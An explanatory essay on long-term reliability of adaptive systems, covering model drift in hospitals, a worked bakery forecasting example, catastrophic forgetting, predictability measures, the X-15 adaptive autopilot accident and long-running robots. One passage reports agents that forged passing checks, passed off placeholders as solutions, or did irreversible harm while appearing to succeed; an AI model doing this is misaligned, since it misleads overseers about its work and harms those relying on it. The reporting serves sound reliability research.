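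|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In Systems A and B, the risk estimates became inaccurate before the ranking of patients did. AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, but the calibration slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have noticed little, but under a rule such as "call the team when the risk passes 20%", the threshold would already have corresponded to a real risk other than 20%.

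The decline was more closely associated with changes in the hospital's work than with changes in its patients. For example, recent vital signs and laboratory results were more often missing when Systems A and B made their predictions. These associations come from four systems in one organisation, so they don't prove what caused the decline. Kopanitsa also excluded systems retrained during the period, so the study can't show whether adaptive versions would have done better.

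Outside medicine, decay can be faster. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) tested programs that use traffic patterns to guess which website somebody is visiting through Tor, a network meant to hide that information. One classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.926 to 0.761 after two months and 0.547 after six, because the websites had changed.

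To look for general patterns, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard kinds of model on each of 32 data sets covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on a year of data, then tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time. Quality declined in 91% of the 128 combinations, although they had picked data sets without abrupt changes. Some models stayed accurate for a year or so and then deteriorated suddenly, while a different kind of model remained accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error hardly grew but the spread of errors did, so the problem was not visible in the average.

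*High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that the 91% figure is not an estimate of how many deployed tools will degrade, and that decay is a risk rather than a certainty. It recommends finding the cause of a decline before retraining.

### Failing without a signal

A pump stops when its motor breaks, but Shadab and Salado (2020) warn in *Towards an Interface Description Template for Reusing AI-enabled Systems* that a failed AI component may keep running and produce wrong outputs, so people notice the failure late.

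One cause of delay is that the right answers arrive after the predictions. In Kopanitsa's study, the hospital knew within one to three days whether System A had been right, but had to wait two to eight weeks for the confirmed diagnoses it needed to check System C. Missing and late inputs are visible at once, so Kopanitsa recommends monitoring them as an early warning, though this can't detect a change in what the inputs mean.

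Removing people from a task can also remove the usual way of checking it. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that hospitals normally audit X-ray reports by looking for discrepancies, which they can't do once radiologists no longer take part in the reporting. It suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI labeled normal. Operators could do this without the system's designers if they had the time.

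### A bakery with a program that adapts

Suppose a bakery installs a program that decides how many loaves to bake each day, and its designers then leave it alone for 1,000 days. Underlying demand is 2,000 loaves on release day and then changes at random, typically by 10 loaves from one day to the next. Actual demand each day also depends on the weather and chance, which typically shift it by 100 loaves.

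Measured in hundreds of loaves, the daily movement of demand has variance *q* = 0.01, and the daily noise has variance *r* = 1. (Variance is the average squared deviation, and its square root gives the typical size of a deviation.) Each evening, the program compares the day's count with its estimate of demand. The difference is the surprise, and the program moves its estimate by a fraction α of it:

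new estimate = old estimate + α × surprise

How accurate is this in the long run? Let *e* be the error, meaning the underlying demand minus the estimate. If demand moves by *w* overnight, the gap becomes *e* + *w*. The day's noise *v* is then added, so the surprise is *e* + *w* + *v*. Moving the estimate by α times the surprise leaves an error of:

*e*(new) = (*e* + *w*) − α(*e* + *w* + *v*) = (1 − α)(*e* + *w*) − α*v*

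The old error, the movement and the noise are independent of each other, so their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient. With *P* for the variance of the error:

*P*(new) = (1 − α)²(*P* + *q*) + α²*r*

After enough days, *P* settles at a value that no longer changes. Setting *P*(new) equal to *P* and solving gives:

*P* = [(1 − α)²*q* + α²*r*] / [α(2 − α)]

The part with *q* is the error from lagging behind demand, and the part with *r* is the error from reacting to noise. At α = 0.01, *P* is about 0.50, a typical error of 71 loaves, because the program follows real changes too slowly. At α = 0.5, *P* is about 0.34, or 58 loaves, because the program treats the effect of every rainy day as a real change in demand. At α = 0.1, *P* is about 0.095, or 31 loaves, which is almost the best possible.

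The designers need to know *q* to choose that rate. Suppose they choose α = 0.1 but demand moves by 100 loaves a day, so that *q* = 1. *P* is then 4.3, and the bakery would do better to bake whatever customers asked for the day before, which gives *P* = 1. If demand doesn't move at all, *P* is 0.053, whereas a program that started with the correct estimate and never changed it would have no error. The program could estimate *q* from its own forecast errors and adjust α to match, but then the rate of adaptation would also change after release.

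### Uncertainty in the results or in the behaviour

A fixed program that bakes 2,000 loaves every day is slightly more accurate than the adaptive program for the first week, because it doesn't react to noise. But its error variance grows by 0.01 a day and reaches 10 after 1,000 days. Its typical error is then 316 loaves, while the adaptive program's is still 31.

The fixed program's actions, however, are easier to predict. On release day, the designers know that it will order 2,000 loaves on day 1,000. They know much less about the adaptive program's order for that day, which will typically be about 315 loaves above or below 2,000.

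On release day, demand on day 1,000 is uncertain, with a variance of 10 for both programs. All of that uncertainty remains in the fixed program's results, whereas the adaptive program moves nearly all of it from the results to the order. Adaptation therefore makes the outcome more predictable but the program's behaviour less predictable.

Engineers don't always separate predictable behavior from predictable performance. Kazakçı (2014) observes in *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence* that reliability requires predictable performance, so a system that can surprise its builders is rarely welcome in expensive projects such as the Curiosity rover. In the bakery, however, the program that performs predictably is the one whose orders would surprise its builders.

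An operator who has seen yesterday's estimate can still usually predict today's to within about 10 loaves, so the large uncertainty about the system's behaviour mainly affects its designers.

Whether it matters that an adaptive system's actions are harder to predict depends on what those actions can do. Nobody is harmed if a bakery bakes 2,300 loaves to meet a demand of 2,300. But suppose the oven overheats above 2,500. The adaptive program has about a 6% chance of ordering more than that on day 1,000, while the fixed program never will. A cap of 2,500 would protect the oven but make the results somewhat less predictable, because some customers would go without bread whenever demand was higher.

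### Where the example breaks

The bakery is a favourable case because demand moves in small steps and the designers know their typical size. But if a competitor opens next door and takes 500 customers overnight, the adaptive program needs about a week to correct half the resulting error and 22 days to correct nine-tenths of it. That is still better than the fixed program, which never corrects it.

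The adaptive program also relies on an accurate count of customers. If a fault in the till makes it count everybody twice, the program will gradually double its order. Once it has, its surprises will show no sign of trouble. The fixed program does not use the till's count, so it is unaffected. Any adaptive system depends on accurate feedback, and a sensor has plenty of time to fail over 1,000 unattended days.

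A worse problem arises if the system influences what it measures. Suppose the program now counts loaves sold instead of everyone who asks for a loaf. The bakery can't sell more than it bakes, so the count can never exceed the estimate. This means a busy day can't raise the order, while each slow day still lowers it. The bakery will bake less and less while the program's records show that it sells nearly everything.

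Real systems have similar loops. Kopanitsa cites work on how clinicians' reactions to alerts can change both the data and the outcomes. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient stays well, a system that learned from the records might count the alert as a false alarm. Such a loop can also become unstable when the system controls the equipment it is learning about, as engineers discovered with adaptive controllers.

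### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

The bakery program adjusts a single number by a rule simple enough that its designers can calculate the program's accuracy in advance. A large neural network may have billions of weights, and no comparable formula exists for calculating its accuracy. It faces a harder form of the same conflict, known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. A learning system has to be plastic enough to acquire new knowledge and stable enough to keep what it has.

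Forgetting is useful for the bakery. At α = 0.1, a count from 30 days ago has only about 4% of the influence of today's count, which is sensible because demand has changed since then. But a network that does many things may have knowledge that is still correct even though it isn't currently in use. The network will need that knowledge again if the old conditions return, a pattern called recurring drift in the survey of drift.

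Shadab and Salado warn that adaptive AI systems are likely to suffer from catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys what a system learned before. Suppose another bakery program has two weights, *a* and *b*, and predicts demand, in hundreds of loaves, as *a* on ordinary days and *a* + *b* on holidays. It has learned from ordinary days that *a* = 20, and *b* is still 0. Then a long holiday season brings a demand of 30. The standard training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. On holidays *a* and *b* have the same effect, so they share the correction equally and end at 25 and 5. The holiday prediction is now right. But on the first ordinary day afterwards, the program orders 2,500 loaves, although customers still want 2,000.

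Weights of 20 and 10 would have been right for both kinds of day. The program didn't find them because it had no examples of ordinary days while it was learning about holidays. In a neural network, very many weights serve several purposes, as *a* does. A common remedy is to store old examples and mix them with new ones during training, which would lead this program to 20 and 10. In a changing world, though, some of the stored examples will describe conditions that no longer exist, and the system can't always identify which ones.

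A network can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In one common design, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If training pushes a unit's weights so far that the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the error, so gradient descent doesn't change them, and the unit keeps outputting zero unless its inputs change. Weights may also grow so large that an ordinary update hardly alters what the network does. As these effects accumulate over a long series of tasks, the network learns new tasks less well than a freshly initialised network would.

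In the bakery example, this would be like α shrinking from 0.1 to 0.01 over the years without anyone changing it. The error variance would rise from 0.095 to 0.50, and a forecast made on release day would be wrong because it was based on a constant learning rate. A system that was adaptive at release could end up behaving much like a fixed one.

Adaptation therefore doesn't guarantee a more predictable outcome in a neural network, though it does in the simple example. A network that keeps learning may do well on this month's cases but badly on a kind of case it last encountered a year ago, and a test on recent data won't reveal the weakness. It may also forget safe behaviour, which is a particular concern with self-evolving agents.

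### Measuring predictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns the idea into a number. Besides the result to predict and how far ahead to predict it, one has to specify a family of predictors and a limit on the data and computing power they may use. Unpredictability is then the average penalty of the best predictor in that family:

unpredictability = minimum over allowed predictors of the expected value of *S*(prediction, actual result)

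*S* is a scoring rule that gives the lowest expected penalty to honest probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event happens at random 70% of the time, the best any predictor can do is forecast 0.7, for an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. When the outcomes follow a pattern, a better predictor could find it and get a lower penalty, so the measure is always relative to the predictors allowed.

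The bakery programs show how the measure behaves. Suppose the designers predict on release day whether each program's estimate will be close enough to underlying demand on day 1,000. If the errors follow a bell curve, the results are:

| Largest acceptable error | Program | Chance of success | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 loaves | Fixed | 25% | 0.19 |
| 100 loaves | Adaptive | 99.9% | 0.001 |
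| 30 loaves | Fixed | 8% | 0.07 |
| 30 loaves | Adaptive | 67% | 0.22 |

The adaptive program performs better and is more predictable under the looser standard. Under the stricter one, the fixed program is more predictable, but only because it almost always fails. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that a system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, and recommends weighing predictability against performance.

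It also proposes a "validity envelope", the largest set of conditions in which a system performs well enough and people can predict its performance accurately enough. The envelope can be limited in time. If the bakery requires a 95% chance of being within 100 loaves, the fixed program meets the requirement for 26 days, while the adaptive program meets it for as long as the assumptions about demand and feedback hold.

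A system can behave simply and still produce results that are hard to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a classifier that assigns every case the same label. Anyone can predict what it will do, but predicting when it will be wrong means solving the original classification problem. Similarly, an operator could predict the fixed bakery program's failures quite well from recent customer counts, but only by tracking demand, which the program itself doesn't do.

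*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) paired 41 language models with "assessors", small programs that estimate, before a model sees a question, how likely it is to answer correctly. If the assessor is good, rejecting the questions with the lowest estimates makes the model more accurate on the rest. The "predictably valid region" is the share of questions that remains once the error rate is below a chosen limit.

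Most of the 492 pairs did little better than chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The region shrank sharply when the limit on errors went from 20% to 10%, and was close to zero for limits below 5%. Results were also worse on questions that differed from the assessors' training set, so in long-term operation a fixed assessor goes out of date too.

Later work did better by describing what each task demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate tasks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields, and rate models on the same scales. If a task needs level 4 on a scale and the model is at level 2, the model will probably fail. Predictors based on these ratings beat those that worked directly from the text, especially on new kinds of task. For coding agents, *Disentangling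 Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.841 using only properties of the task, before the agent had started. Such a predictor can identify hard tasks, but it can't predict which of two attempts at the same task will fail.

That second kind of uncertainty is substantial. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same tasks five times each. They measured consistency of outcome as the average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They separately measured how consistently the agents acted by comparing the types and order of their actions.

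Outcomes were only modestly consistent, even for the newest models in the study. The agents tended to choose similar types of action on each attempt, but in a different order. Unlike the bakery's fixed program, an agent with frozen weights doesn't do exactly the same thing every day, so leaving a language model unchanged does much less to make its behaviour predictable than the simple example suggests.

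An agent can also appear to succeed while doing something unacceptable. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found agents that forged a passing check or presented a placeholder as a solution, and others that did irreversible harm on the way to a successful result. A measure based only on the final result would have counted these as successes. Predictable outcomes are therefore only as useful as the definition of an acceptable outcome. For agents that can delete files or spend money, that definition has to cover some of what they do along the way.

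All these scores describe a system as it was when someone tested it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests over time, since reliability may decline unnoticed as conditions drift from those of the original test. For systems that retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the properties to evaluate. If a till has been double-counting for a month, repairing it doesn't immediately correct the bakery program's estimate, and someone has to be able to reset that estimate.

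## How can an adaptive controller work well for a long time and then fail?

The bakery program forecasts demand but doesn't influence it, since the same number of customers arrive however many loaves it orders. A controller changes the thing it measures. Cruise control measures a car's speed and adjusts the throttle, which changes the speed it measures next. Engineers call this feedback. In a feedback loop, a bad adjustment can make the results inaccurate and can also start an oscillation that keeps itself going.

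The gain of a controller is how strongly it reacts to an error. Someone adjusting a shower has a high gain if they turn the tap a long way for each degree of error. The water takes a few seconds to reach them, so they keep turning the tap after they have turned it far enough, and the shower alternates between scalding and freezing. With a low gain, they reach a comfortable temperature slowly. The most common industrial controller, as Hernández and colleagues describe it, reacts to the current error, how fast the error is changing and the error accumulated so far. An engineer normally sets the gain for each reaction once. If the equipment later wears or its surroundings change, those gains may become too high or too low.

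### Retuning from a reference model

According to Hovakimyan's *L1 adaptive control*, autopilot designers in the early 1950s found that no single set of gains worked across a wide range of altitudes and speeds. One solution was gain scheduling, in which engineers calculate gains for each flight condition beforehand and the autopilot switches between them. The other was to let the autopilot adjust its own gains.

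A model-reference adaptive controller does this by comparing the equipment with a small simulation, the reference model, which receives the same command. Suppose the equipment obeys

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*

where *x* is the quantity to control, *x*′ is its rate of change, *u* is the controller's action, and *a* is a number that the designers don't know. They want *x* to follow the reference model

*x*ₘ′ = −*x*ₘ + *r*

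where *r* is the operator's command. If the controller applies *u* = *r* − *kx*, the equipment behaves like the model when the gain *k* equals *a* + 1. Since nobody knows *a*, the controller starts from a guess and retunes *k* using the error *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ:

*k*′ = γ*ex*

Here γ sets the speed of adaptation. The rule comes from a method of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which Lavretsky (2024), in *Adaptive Control*, teaches before any adaptive controller. The method combines the error in *x* and the error in the gain in one quantity:

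*V* = *e*² + (*k* − *a* − 1)²/γ

Under this rule, *V* changes at a rate of −2*e*², so it can never rise. The error and the gain therefore both stay bounded, whatever the value of *a*.

The proof assumes that the equation for the equipment is complete. If a constant disturbance *d* also pushes on *x*, as a steady crosswind pushes on an aircraft, the rate of change of *V* becomes −2*e*² + 2*de*. This is positive whenever *e* is between 0 and *d*, so *V* can rise again once the error is small, and nearly all of that rise comes from the gain.

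### A failure after 21 minutes

Suppose the command is zero, so that *x* should stay at zero. The error is then *x* itself, and the rule becomes *k*′ = γ*x*². To keep the arithmetic short, let *a* be zero too. A constant disturbance *d* pushes on *x*, and the controller's reaction takes effect after a delay *T*:

*x*′(*t*) = *d* − *kx*(*t* − *T*)

While *k* changes slowly, *x* settles where the reaction balances the disturbance, at *x* = *d*/*k*. That is never zero, so the gain never stops rising. Putting *d*/*k* into the rule gives *k*′ = γ*d*²/*k*², and integrating from a small initial gain gives:

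*k*³ = 3γ*d*²*t*

The delay limits how high the gain can safely go. A steady oscillation, *x* = sin ω*t*, satisfies the equation without the disturbance if ω = *k* and ω*T* = π/2, which means that the reaction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. When *kT* exceeds π/2, about 1.57, each swing is larger than the last. With *T* = 0.1 seconds and γ = *d* = 1, the limit is a gain of 15.7:

| Time | Gain *k* | Error *x* | *kT* |
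|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 1 minute | 5.6 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 10 minutes | 12.2 | 0.08 | 1.22 |
| 21.5 minutes (1,290 seconds) | 15.7 | 0.06 | 1.57 |

The error shrinks until the limit, so engineers who recorded only the error in a ten-minute test would see steady improvement. They could find the problem by giving the equipment a push. A push after ten minutes would make *x* swing back and forth, with each swing a little under half the size of the one before. After 20 minutes, each swing would be only about 7% smaller than the one before. Beyond the limit, the growing oscillation makes *x*² larger, which raises the gain even faster. The rule cannot lower the gain again, because *x*² is never negative.

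Smaller disturbances delay the failure but don't prevent it. If the disturbance is a tenth as large, the gain takes 100 times as long to reach its limit, about 36 hours. With a disturbance of 0.0064, it takes about a year. Reacting to accumulated error would cancel a constant disturbance completely, but a disturbance that keeps changing would still keep *x*² above zero on average.

*Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels* (Antsaklis, 2019) ranks an adaptive controller above a fixed one because it can keep equipment stable through larger changes in its parameters. That is right if the parameter *a* changes a lot. But under a small disturbance and a constant delay, a fixed controller with a gain of 10 would have an error of 0.1 and run indefinitely.

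### The stability debate

Around 1980, several groups of theorists proved that adaptive controllers would remain stable with a broad class of equipment, assuming no disturbances and a known limit on the equipment's complexity. Charles Rohrs and colleagues (1985) challenged the practical value of these results in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They took a controller designed for very simple equipment and simulated it controlling equipment that also had much faster behaviour, of a kind that engineers usually leave out of their models. With a constant command and a small sine-wave disturbance in the measurements, the output settled near its target, stayed there for a long time, and then diverged. A command containing a sine wave of a particular frequency could also cause instability. Since real equipment always has some behaviour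 that the model omits, they concluded that engineers couldn't rely on the existing algorithms.

The control theorist Karl Johan Åström replied that the examples were unusually hard on the controllers. The sine-wave command had a frequency at which the model was badly wrong, and the constant command gave the controller too little information to tune itself. This explained the failures, but the second problem can occur in ordinary factory use, where equipment may hold the same setting for weeks.

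Brian Anderson's *Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena* (1985) explains what happens in such quiet periods. Suppose a controller models each reading as *A* times the previous reading plus *B* times the input. If the reading stays at 6 and the input at 2, then *A* = 0.5 and *B* = 1.5 fit the data perfectly. But so do *A* = 1.1 and *B* = −0.3, which would mean the input has the opposite effect. Small amounts of noise can make the estimates wander from one good fit to another until the controller's action destabilises the equipment. The resulting oscillation provides varied data, so the estimates become accurate again, the oscillation dies away, and the wandering resumes. An operator would see long periods of calm with occasional bursts of violent movement.

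### Four remedies and their costs

In the 21-minute example, the most direct way to stop the gain near 10 is to cap it, which leaves a permanent error of 0.1. The designers have to know the delay to choose a safe cap. If a worn valve lengthens the delay from 0.1 to 0.16 seconds, the stability limit falls to 9.8 and a cap of 10 is too high.

A dead zone switches off adaptation while the error is small. If the zone covers errors below 0.1, the gain stops at 10 after about five and a half minutes. The designers need to know how large the disturbance can be. If it doubles, the gain would have to reach 20 to bring the error into the zone, and the loop would become unstable first. The controller also never corrects an error inside the zone.

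A leak continually pulls the gain back towards zero:

*k*′ = γ*x*² − σ*k*

The gain settles where the two terms cancel, at *k*³ = γ*d*²/σ, so *k* is 10 if σ = 0.001. Doubling the disturbance would raise it to 15.9, just over the limit. The leak also makes the controller lose what it has learned. If the disturbance stops for an hour, the gain falls to about 0.3, and when the disturbance returns, the error is at first far larger than 0.1. If the equipment is unstable on its own, the leak can itself cause bursting, in which the gain falls until *x* starts to run away, rises in response, and then falls again.

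Deliberate test signals keep the data varied, which prevents the wandering that Anderson described. They suit controllers that estimate the properties of the equipment, but they would harm the simple controller in the example, whose gain rises whenever *x* moves. They also disturb the equipment constantly, so a paper mill would have to vary the thickness of its paper on purpose. The signals must also avoid frequencies at which the model is wrong. The sine-wave command in Rohrs and colleagues' simulations was at such a frequency.

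During the 1980s, Petros Ioannou, Petar Kokotović, Kumpati Narendra, Anuradha Annaswamy and others proved that controllers with such modifications keep every signal within bounds, provided that the disturbances are bounded and the omitted behaviour is small enough. This result is weaker than the original because the error need not shrink to zero. It also depends on figures that the designers choose before release, and the delay or the disturbance may exceed them over a year without intervention.

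### The MH-96 and its record

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried to 45,000 feet and released. It flew so fast and high that its control surfaces had a powerful effect at some points in a flight and almost none at others. In 1959, the US Air Force commissioned Honeywell's MH-96, an adaptive system intended to make the aircraft respond the same way throughout a flight. Engineers installed it in only one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3.

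NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the mechanism. Like the controllers above, the MH-96 compared the aircraft's rotation with a reference model, but it set its gain using oscillations in the control loop instead of the difference from the model. It raised the gain until the loop was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate slightly. A filter isolated signals near the frequency of that oscillation, and a device called the gain changer lowered the gain when they were stronger than a preset level and raised it when they were weaker. In thin air, where the control surfaces had little effect, the gain rose to its maximum without the system needing to measure the air.

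The MH-96 thus relied on one signal to show whether its gain was right. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes two ways that signal could lead to the wrong gain. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements contained some of the same frequencies as that signal, so the gain changer lowered the gain unnecessarily. A very large signal saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen.

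The system still had an excellent record. In 65 flights over almost six years, it had only two persistent failures that affected its performance, and the pilot noticed just one. It also worked when engineers fitted a distorted tail surface and coated another with half an inch of experimental material. Pilots considered it much better than the fixed-gain system outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, and about equal elsewhere. But flights averaged 12 minutes after release, so the whole record covers about 13 hours.

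There had also been warnings. According to NASA, the gain strayed from its intended value on every flight, usually without consequences. On one flight, electrical noise reduced the gain so much that the pilot switched to manual control. On two others, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the pitch controls were using all the available movement of the tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll. However, oscillation also occurred without the adaptive system. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) reports a self-sustaining oscillation, or limit cycle, during the first 45 X-15 flights, before the MH-96 flew.

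### The flight of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs a flight by Major Michael Adams that was planned to reach 250,000 feet. Adams left the B-52 at 10:30:07. A minute later, the motor of an experimental probe in a wing-tip pod began to produce electrical arcs. Nobody had tested the probe for such conditions. The interference disrupted the data reaching the ground for almost three minutes. Adams soon reported two malfunction lights, then rocked the wings for an experiment, banking further than planned. The nose began to drift slowly to the right.

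The interference kept lowering the gain. In the lower atmosphere this would hardly have mattered, but at high altitude the X-15 steered with small rockets. To save fuel, the MH-96 switched them on when its average gain rose above 90% and off when it fell below 60%. Thompson and Welsh found that the rockets were off for most of the flight above the atmosphere. Adams had no light to show him when they were off. Each time he began a scheduled manoeuvre, the rockets happened to have just come back on, so the aircraft seemed to respond.

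After the aircraft passed its highest point, at more than 260,000 feet, Adams switched to a separate stick that controlled the rockets directly. The main attitude instrument had two modes, and he apparently read it as if it were in the usual one. The resulting corrections turned the nose further from the direction of travel, until at about 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways. Meanwhile, ground control told him three times that things looked "real good". At 10:34:01, Adams reported a spin.

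The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. During the spin, violent motion and large control movements had hidden the signal that would normally lower the gain, and the gain had risen to its maximum. As the air thickened, that gain became far too high. At 10:34:37, the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them, 26 degrees a second, and the gain changer did not lower the gain. Because pitch and roll depended on the same surfaces, the pilot, Adams, lost effective control of both. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up, and Adams died.

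### How much the adaptive system was to blame

According to NASA, the accident board concluded that distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo had together led Adams to let the aircraft turn off course. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended a heading indicator for the control room. A NASA team reopened the case decades later. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put more weight than the board had on electrical, control and instrument failures, which affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during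 the climb or the experimental manoeuvre. They judged that the flight could very probably have been recovered if ground control had ended the mission when the malfunctions appeared.

The adaptive system had no part in the arcing, the misread instrument or the decision to continue. It contributed to the spin by cutting off the steering rockets, which would otherwise have resisted the turn, though engineers could have avoided this by not linking the rockets to the gain. It was much more directly responsible for the break-up, which Barshi and colleagues attribute to the limit cycle. They think Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to the other stick, as the procedure required.

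Thompson and Welsh argue that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation. They still blame the adaptive feature, because it was supposed to work despite such practical limitations. They also doubt that most aircraft needed it, because fixed gains had given the other X-15s satisfactory handling at more than six times the speed of sound.

This failure differed from the slow drift in the example because the MH-96 kept its gain near the limit by design, and the gain went wrong within minutes. But in both cases good performance was a poor guide to how close the system was to instability. The earlier flights had tested the X-15-3 against many changes in the aircraft, but not against electrical noise, a spin and a saturated actuator together.

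### Would a modern controller have saved the aircraft?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tried to answer this by simulating the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off course, paused at about 15 degrees, and later entered a spin with oscillating gains, much as in the accident. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not rock its wings excessively or recover from the spin.

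Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that had gains calculated in advance for many flight conditions and an adaptive part to compensate for faults. The new controller had a Lyapunov proof of stability. When an actuator reaches its limit, part of the error comes from the limit rather than from bad tuning, so the controller subtracts that part before it adapts. In the simulation, it recovered from the same fault and completed the manoeuvre. They concluded that every one of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

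The simulation doesn't support so strong a claim. It shows that the new design copes with a damaged control surface, but the original trouble was noise that lowered the gain and switched off the steering rockets. The simulated aircraft had no steering rockets, and an automatic controller replaced the pilot, so nobody could misread an instrument. The proof also deals with limits on how far a surface can move, whereas the surfaces on the X-15-3 reached the limit on how fast they could move. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) more cautiously describe how the controller and the aircraft might have interacted to cause the crash.

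Later work has tried to make adaptation fast without making the control action abrupt. The method in *L1 adaptive control* (2011) separates the speed of adaptation from robustness, which is the ability to stay stable when the model is somewhat wrong. Its estimates can change quickly, but a filter keeps their rapid fluctuations from reaching the actuators. The filter also keeps the controller from cancelling disturbances that change too fast.

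Adaptive controllers remain hard to certify. Orr and VanZwieten argue in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* that many adaptive designs are infeasible for high-risk vehicles because engineers either can't analyse the designs' stability in a realistic model or can't reconcile the analysis with established requirements. NASA's Space Launch System rocket therefore keeps a conventional controller with scheduled gains and adds a small adaptive part, which multiplies the overall gain by a factor between fixed limits. The factor rises if the rocket departs from a reference model and falls if a harmful oscillation appears. Otherwise it gradually returns to 1, which restores the gains that engineers tested before launch.

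## What have robots and spacecraft shown over months of operation?

Robots in ordinary buildings have run for weeks at a time, and rovers on Mars have run for years. They are better evidence of what keeps a machine working while its surroundings change than a rocket's controller, which has to adapt for only a few minutes.

### Robots in a care home and in offices

*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports four deployments of mobile robots, two in a care home for elderly people and two in offices. In the care home, the robot guided visitors, helped with walking therapy and showed the day's menu and news on a touch screen. In the offices, it checked whether anyone had left a fire exit open and looked for unusual movements.

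The team used two measures, neither of which covers how well a robot did its tasks. Total system lifetime is how long a robot stays available for autonomous work. It resets to zero if the robot fails in a way it can't recover from, or if an expert has to do something that people on site could not easily do. A robot could achieve a long lifetime by doing nothing, so the team also measured autonomy percentage, the share of permitted working time that the robot spent on tasks.

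| Deployment | Total running time | Separate runs | Longest run | Time spent on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, 2014 | 20 days 19 hours | 18 | 7 days 3 hours | 39% |
| Offices, 2014 | 21 days | 18 | 6 days 19 hours | 18% |
| Care home, 2015 | 27 days 8 hours | 5 | 15 days 6 hours | 54% |
| Offices, 2015 | 35 days 3 hours | 2 | 28 days | 51% |

The robots ran for a total of 104 days over 43 runs, which lasted 58 hours on average. They travelled 116 km and completed 8,444 tasks.

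Much of the system was fixed. For each deployment, the team made a laser map of the building and marked by hand the places the robot could visit, the routes between them and the areas it had to avoid. The laser map didn't change when people moved the furniture, but this did little harm because the map showed mostly walls. Whenever the robot docked to charge, it reset its estimated position to the dock's, so errors in the estimate could build up only between charges.

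Within this structure, the robots learned from records of how long each route took and whether they got through. Software looked for regular cycles in the records. For example, a corridor might be crowded every weekday at lunchtime. The robots used the resulting estimates for the current time of day to choose routes that were quick and likely to succeed.

The care-home robot learned in the same way where and when people would use its screen. If it had always gone to the place with the highest predicted chance, it would have learned nothing about the others. It therefore chose at random, favouring places where the chance *p* was high and places where it was uncertain. The measure of uncertainty was entropy:

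*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy is 1 when *p*, the probability of finding an audience, is 0.5 and 0.47 when *p* is 0.9, so the robot makes more exploratory visits to a place with even odds than to one where it is almost sure of an audience. The number of people using the screen each day rose over the deployment, but there was no control group.

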